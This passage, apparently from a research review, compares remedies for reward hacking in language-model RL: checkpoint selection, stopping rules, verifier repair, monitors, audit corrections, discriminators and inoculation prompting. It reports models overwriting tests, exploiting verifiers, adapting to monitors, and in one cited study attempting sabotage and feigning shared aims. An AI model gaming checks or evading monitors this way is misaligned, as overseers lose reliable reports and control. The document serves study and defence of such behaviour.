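Both log probabilities are averages per word-piece. The gap is normally negative, because a response written with the rubric in view is less likely without it. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the gap moves towards zero.

Suppose the word-pieces in these responses have a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and, at the start of training, 0.40 without it. The self-gap is then log(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. If the probability without the rubric rises to 0.48 halfway through training, the gap shrinks to −0.04. If it then falls to 0.44, the gap widens to −0.13. The team would keep the halfway checkpoint, because after that the model moved away from what it would write if it were trying to follow the rubric.

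In the experiments, a panel of three stronger judges provided the reference reward. With the weaker training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the self-gap came closest to zero at about the same time as the panel's score peaked:

| Model trained on medical questions | Best step by the panel | Best step by the self-gap | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 | 475 |
| 14 billion parameters | 200 | 200 | 450 |
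| 32 billion parameters | 400 | 325 | 400 |

Choosing the checkpoint by self-gap lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward. Choosing the one with the highest training reward, which came at or near the end, lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The self-gap was therefore a good guide, but even the late checkpoints lost little, because the panel's score had mostly levelled off rather than fallen. The decline was larger on HealthBench, where the smallest model ended about 5% below its peak.

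For the largest model, the panel's score was highest at the last checkpoint, so stopping at step 325 would have saved computation without improving quality. The comparison also uses the whole run to find each peak. A team tracking the self-gap during training would have to train past the peak to recognise it, then return to an earlier checkpoint.

The researchers checked two other explanations for the signal, the shrinking gap. One was that the model had simply become worse at following a visible rubric, but the panel's scores for those responses stayed high throughout, between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine. The other was that responses had become longer and more formulaic, but they grew most in the runs with the weaker verifier, where the gap stopped shrinking. Each setting had only one training run, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the results vary between repetitions.

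Stopping training at the best checkpoint did not avoid reward hacking, which had already begun by then. At the first measurement in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as satisfied, and by the end they rejected 65%. The model was learning useful things while exploiting the verifier, so the best checkpoint's score still included many undeserved points.

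The self-gap also can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself. With the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the self-gap kept moving towards zero until near the end of training, so the team would have continued training if they had relied on it. Judges preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they assessed overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise.

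About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A model that follows such a rubric closely will tend to write long answers, whether it sees the rubric or has learned its contents. The researchers compared only the original and final models in this way, so a checkpoint between them may have been better than both.

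This limitation is consistent with the proof that a training record alone can't reveal hacking. The self-gap also uses the rubric's text and the model's interpretation of it, so it is only as good as those two sources. It would be hard to use with a strict mathematics verifier, because a model shown the reference answer would probably copy the number and write little about how to solve the problem.

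### Stopping after two lower scores

A fall in the score on an independent test is a more direct signal. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for companies that train models for many customers on shared computers. The rule ends a run when the model's test score has fallen twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the computers to another job.

The rule is for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned model of people's preferences provides the reward. The researchers tested it only in a simulator, with 200 jobs at a time and five repetitions. About 80% of the jobs used this kind of training. Of those, 60% followed an artificial curve in which the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. Scores for the other 40% improved, with some noise, until the end. EvalStop received the test scores but not the information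 about which jobs were set to decline.

| Rule for stopping | Stops that were justified | Hacked runs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped | Planned computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the test score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Halfway through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

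The fixed limits saved the most computation, but only by ending every run that used a learned reward, healthy or not. The share of healthy jobs stopped is below 100%, apparently because the figure also includes other kinds of fine-tuning, which these limits didn't affect. The halfway limit also ended every hacked run too early, before its peak.

Training loss, the quantity the training algorithm minimizes, was a poor signal because it levelled off at about the same point in healthy and hacked runs.

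The results depend on how often the team tests the model. By default, the simulated tests came after every 15% of training, so a run that peaked at 60% had only two or three tests left. Requiring four falls in a row therefore stopped almost no runs. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation with a test every 5% of training, but less than 1% with a test every 30%.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise in the test scores and the share of hacked runs. At least 91% of stops were still justified when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.05, and at least 89% when hacked runs made up 20% to 80% of the training runs with learned rewards.

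Detection may be harder in practice than in the simulator, where every hacked run peaks and then declines and every healthy run keeps improving. Many real runs level off. If true accuracy is flat and the errors in successive test scores are independent, the chance that any three consecutive scores show two falls in a row is one in six. Over ten tests, the chance of seeing this at least once is about 77%. Stopping on a true plateau loses no accuracy, but slow improvement hidden by noise would look much the same. A larger test set would reduce these false alarms. Requiring three falls would too, but it would also delay justified stops.

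The rule also works only if hacking lowers the test score, so in RLVR the test needs a better grader than the training verifier. In Tan's run, for example, exploits also raised the score on separate tasks, so EvalStop would have let the run continue.

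## How do other remedies compare with a limit on training?

Stopping training early leaves the verifier's flaw in place, so at best a team keeps the model as it was before the flaw did much damage. Other remedies change the reward, the training problems or the update, and most of them need outside information about correctness, which a limit does not. A useful remedy has to reduce hacking and still let true accuracy rise, since a team can always avoid hacking by not training at all.

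### Repairing the verifier

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole. When Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems without letting it replace the tests, the model almost never hacked and got better at programming. In the train puzzles, a stricter verifier also kept shortcuts near zero.

Counting errors is a poor way to decide which of many known flaws to fix first. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, two repairs each removed 64 errors. Rejecting the one wrong answer that passed on every problem left true accuracy 8 or 38 points higher, depending on the learning rate, than rejecting 64 wrong answers that each passed on only one problem. At the learning rate with the larger gap, the first repair did better in nine of ten repetitions.

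The average verifier reward ended at 0.973 or above with either repair, so you could not have told from the training log which one was better. The gap was only 6 points when each problem had its own weights. Most of the 38-point gap therefore seems to come from shared weights spreading mistakes from one problem to another.

Developers should look for wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the model already gives on many problems, though someone still has to recognise those answers as wrong. Repairs can also be incomplete. In one case, blocking one fake answer led a model to exploit another within 20 steps.

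### Changing the problems

A team can also remove problems that are easy to guess. A model guessing at a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right each time and a 90% chance of earning the reward at least once in eight guesses. If the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, the chance for eight guesses is about 0.8%. To find guessable problems, a team can have the model answer each one several times without any working, then discard those it gets right.

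This filter needs only the reference answers. It should reduce the reward for right answers that the model did not work out, which the rubric reward in the Miracle Steps experiment is also meant to do. But it won't stop exploits such as the lone bracket or the overwritten tests, which pass no matter how hard the answer is to guess. It may also discard easy problems that the model can solve without guessing.

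Losing the easy problems could be a mistake, because they can protect against hacking. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, hacking emerged in fewer runs on easy problems than on hard ones, with or without a monitor. In SimHack's experiments, however, sorting problems so that the easiest came first made hacking start earlier.

Giving partial credit for each test passed, another way to reward honest attempts, made little difference. Hacking began slightly later on average, but the delay was not statistically significant.

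### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

A monitor can also change training when it detects reward hacking. Wong and colleagues used a language-model judge or a classifier of the model's activations to check every response during training. They either subtracted 3 points from the reward for flagged responses, which cancels the reward for passing the tests, or excluded those responses when calculating advantages.

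When hacking starts to spread, honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, and at that rate a monitor must be right more than about 83% of the time for a penalty to make honesty more rewarding than hacking. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, including 0.5 for code that compiles and subtracting penalties from false alarms. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65.

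The researchers simulated monitors of different accuracy by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Even simulated monitors that were only 70% accurate suppressed hacking at least as well as the real judge and classifier, although the real ones had been about as accurate or better before training. Models can adapt to a real monitor during training, but not to random errors.

With the real monitors in their standard form, most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge performed slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained with the classifier performed slightly worse. Better judges helped, but testing the judges before training did not show which were better. Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 each judged about 85% of a fixed set of responses correctly, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with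 Qwen3-235B.

Dropping responses labeled as hacks can fail even when the labels are perfect. Four of ten runs ended in hacking although the training software had removed every successful hack. It had kept failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct programs that overwrote them unnecessarily, so overwriting could still spread. In the team's first LeetCode experiments, with three runs per setting, a penalty based on perfect labels kept hacking near zero. Across monitors of different accuracy, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that dropped responses and in one that used penalties. At the same monitor accuracy, however, performance was about 2 points higher with dropping than with penalties.

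Penalties did not reduce hacking when they were small or when the monitor rarely flagged anything. Doubling the penalty and scaling it to the monitor's score suppressed hacking better, but in 40% of those runs the model ended up giving only incorrect answers.

Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge on their two other tasks. On patients' questions, agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance did not drop. On biographies, the hacking rate fell by 86.2 points. The share of claims that the verifier could confirm rose from 11% without a monitor to 32%, but it reached 49% in a model trained with balanced rewards. The same approach with an activation classifier lowered hacking in the biographies by only 9 points.

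*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports more encouraging results on the coding and medical tasks, where its best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods removed hacking completely without affecting performance. Both works report that results vary between runs, so a single successful run is weak evidence for any of these interventions.

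### Using labels to correct the update

Moya and colleagues use outside information more directly. During training, an auditor labels a random sample of accepted responses as correct or hacked. The training software uses the labelled hacks to find which change to the weights would make hacking more common, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Done naively, this can make correct answers rarer as well, because they depend on the same weights. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how many responses pass:

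correction = −λ × (h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) × g)

g is the direction that most quickly raises the acceptance rate, h is the direction that most quickly raises the rate of hacks, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If g is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the part in brackets is (0, 4), which is at right angles to g. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so if the correction lowers the number of hacks without changing the number accepted, it must raise the number of correct answers by the same amount. This equality is exact only for very small steps, and only if the verifier rejects no correct answers.

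Moya and colleagues tested this method, projected audit correction, on the digit-replacement task in which copying a hint fools the verifier. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Labels per run | Correct responses | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, every accepted response labelled | 292.6 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
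| With correction, a quarter labelled | 72.0 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With half the accepted responses labelled, 93.9% of responses were correct and 5.2% were hacks. No limit on the GRPO run could have come close to these results, because correctness fell during training.

Removing part of the correction mainly made learning faster. After five rounds, 85.0% of responses to a separate set of prompts were correct, compared with 65.6% with the whole correction. By the end, the partial correction did about as well as the whole one, with 98.4% of responses correct under full labelling.

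Seventy-two labels take little work, but these runs had only 320 responses each, while the LeetCode runs had 102,400. If 60% of those passed, labelling a quarter of the passing responses would take about 15,000 judgments. A team could label a smaller share, but then each labelled hack has to be weighted more heavily, which makes the correction noisier. The labels in the experiment were also error-free, and hacks were common from the start. The correction would be much less reliable with a fallible judge, or with an exploit that appears once in a thousand responses.

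### Comparing responses with good examples

Examples of good work can take the place of labels. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish human-written responses from those of the model in training. The reward is

verifier reward × probability that the response came from the demonstrations

A wrong answer that the verifier rejects earns nothing. A hack that passes the verifier but looks unlike the demonstrations, so that the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.05, earns 0.05, while a correct answer that resembles them might earn 0.9. Adding the verifier's score and the probability instead of multiplying them would give the hack 1.05, and this version was less effective against hacking in the team's tests. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training, so it can learn to recognise a new hack once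 it becomes common in the model's responses.

The researchers tested the method on Countdown-Code, the number game in which a model can edit its own test. OpenAI's o4-mini, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them were hacks. With ordinary RLVR, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, it hacked 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with a perfect verifier.

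The low hacking rate is a little surprising. If the discriminator perfectly estimated how common hacks were in the two sets of responses, it would give a hack the score

share of hacks in demonstrations / (share in demonstrations + share in the model's accepted responses)

When 96% of the model's accepted responses are hacks, a hack scores 0.10 / 1.06, or about 0.09, and an honest answer scores about 0.96. When only 1% are hacks, a hack scores about 0.91 and an honest answer about 0.48. A discriminator that scored responses this way would let hacking rise again towards 10%, the rate in the demonstrations. The actual discriminator was evidently stricter, which is encouraging, but that strictness may not be dependable.

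The method also worked with human demonstrations, though that experiment didn't test for hacking. Using 22,000 human repairs of faulty programs, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the model's changes about as small as people's. Ordinary RLVR reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program. Damani and colleagues warn that training a model and a discriminator together can be unstable. The method also requires a good supply of mostly honest examples, and it may discourage correct solutions that no demonstrator would have thought of.

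### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty needs no labels or examples, but it did little to prevent hacking in these experiments. Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 in the LeetCode runs, and all ten unmonitored runs on the hard problems still ended in hacking. Damani and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 in the number game, and the model hacked more than 96% of the time with each one. They point out that a hacked response can reuse most of the words and code of an honest one, so the penalty for it may be small.

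A much stronger penalty can keep hacking at its original rate, but it also limits learning. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, the stronger penalty preserved wrong answers that training would otherwise have removed, and true accuracy fell by about 16 points.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards because it slows training. It proposes penalising large gradients instead, on the theory that a slight change in behaviour often loses much of the reward from a hack but less of the reward from a good solution. In a run with a language-model judge, gradients grew as hacking increased, and penalising them prevented the collapse in true reward. The method also outperformed the alternatives on mathematics with rule-based rewards.

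That is promising, but a penalty on gradients contains no information about which answers are correct. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, hacks became more common despite this penalty. It removed either hacks or correct answers, whichever the model could produce less robustly. An exploit that works on every problem, such as overwriting the tests, need not be fragile.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

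Hacking can do harm beyond poor work on the training task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks and then trained it on real programming environments from Anthropic. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by attempting sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims.

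If training stops only after hacking appears, the checkpoint with the best accuracy may already have learned to hack, as it had in the rubric experiments. An accuracy test would not show whether the hacking had affected the model's behaviour elsewhere. Going back to a checkpoint from before the hacking began is safer, even if it scores lower.

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that exploiting the reward is acceptable, and they leave this instruction out when they use the model. The idea is that a model with permission to hack is less likely to learn to break rules in general. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, this prevented much of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack.

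It is less reliable at reducing hacking itself. In Wong and colleagues' first LeetCode experiments, some models trained this way seldom hacked once the instruction was removed, while others hacked almost all the time. The most protective prompt also lowered performance the most. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the concern that common interventions can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A model that behaves well without the training prompt might still misbehave when given a similar one.

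### Combining remedies with a limit

| Remedy | Effect on hacking | Effect on true accuracy | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch limit | Prevents it only if the run ends before onset | Also ends useful learning | None to apply, but an estimate of onset to set it well |
| Stopping on a signal | Limits further growth | Can keep the best checkpoint | Usually an independent grader |
| Repairing the verifier | Removes the repaired exploit | Can keep rising | Knowledge of the flaw |
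| Removing guessable problems | Fewer lucky rewards, but general exploits remain | Uncertain | Reference answers |
| Adding easier problems | 6 of 10 runs hacked instead of 10 | About 4 points higher among hacked runs | Estimates of difficulty |
| Penalising or dropping flagged responses | Ranges from no effect to full suppression | Often lower than without the loophole | A monitor and examples to calibrate it |
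| Projected audit correction | 1.7% to 5.2% of responses, compared with 97.2% | Rose from 30.5% to between 93.9% and 97.2% | Correctness labels during training |
| Discriminator | 1%, compared with over 96% | Rose from 20% to 60% | Mostly honest demonstrations |
| KL penalty | Little effect at the usual strengths | Can fall at high strengths | None |
| Inoculation prompting | Varies widely | Can fall | An idea of what hacking might look like |

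An epoch limit complements a repaired verifier. Repairs help most against exploits that work on many problems, while a limit helps most against the remaining errors that are tied to single problems. Training on easier problems can also make a limit more useful, because it delays hacking and leaves more time for useful training.

Audit labels work well with signal-based stopping because the labels that correct the update also give an estimate of the hacked share, so a team can see whether the correction is working and stop if it isn't. A team that penalises flagged responses needs a separate grader to decide when to stop, because the monitor's verdicts are part of the reward. A KL penalty adds little to a step limit, since both restrict how far the model moves regardless of what it is learning.

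Stopping training at the first sign of hacking can also keep another remedy from working. When Damani and colleagues trained with the discriminator, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. A strict stopping rule would have ended that run just before the hacking declined.
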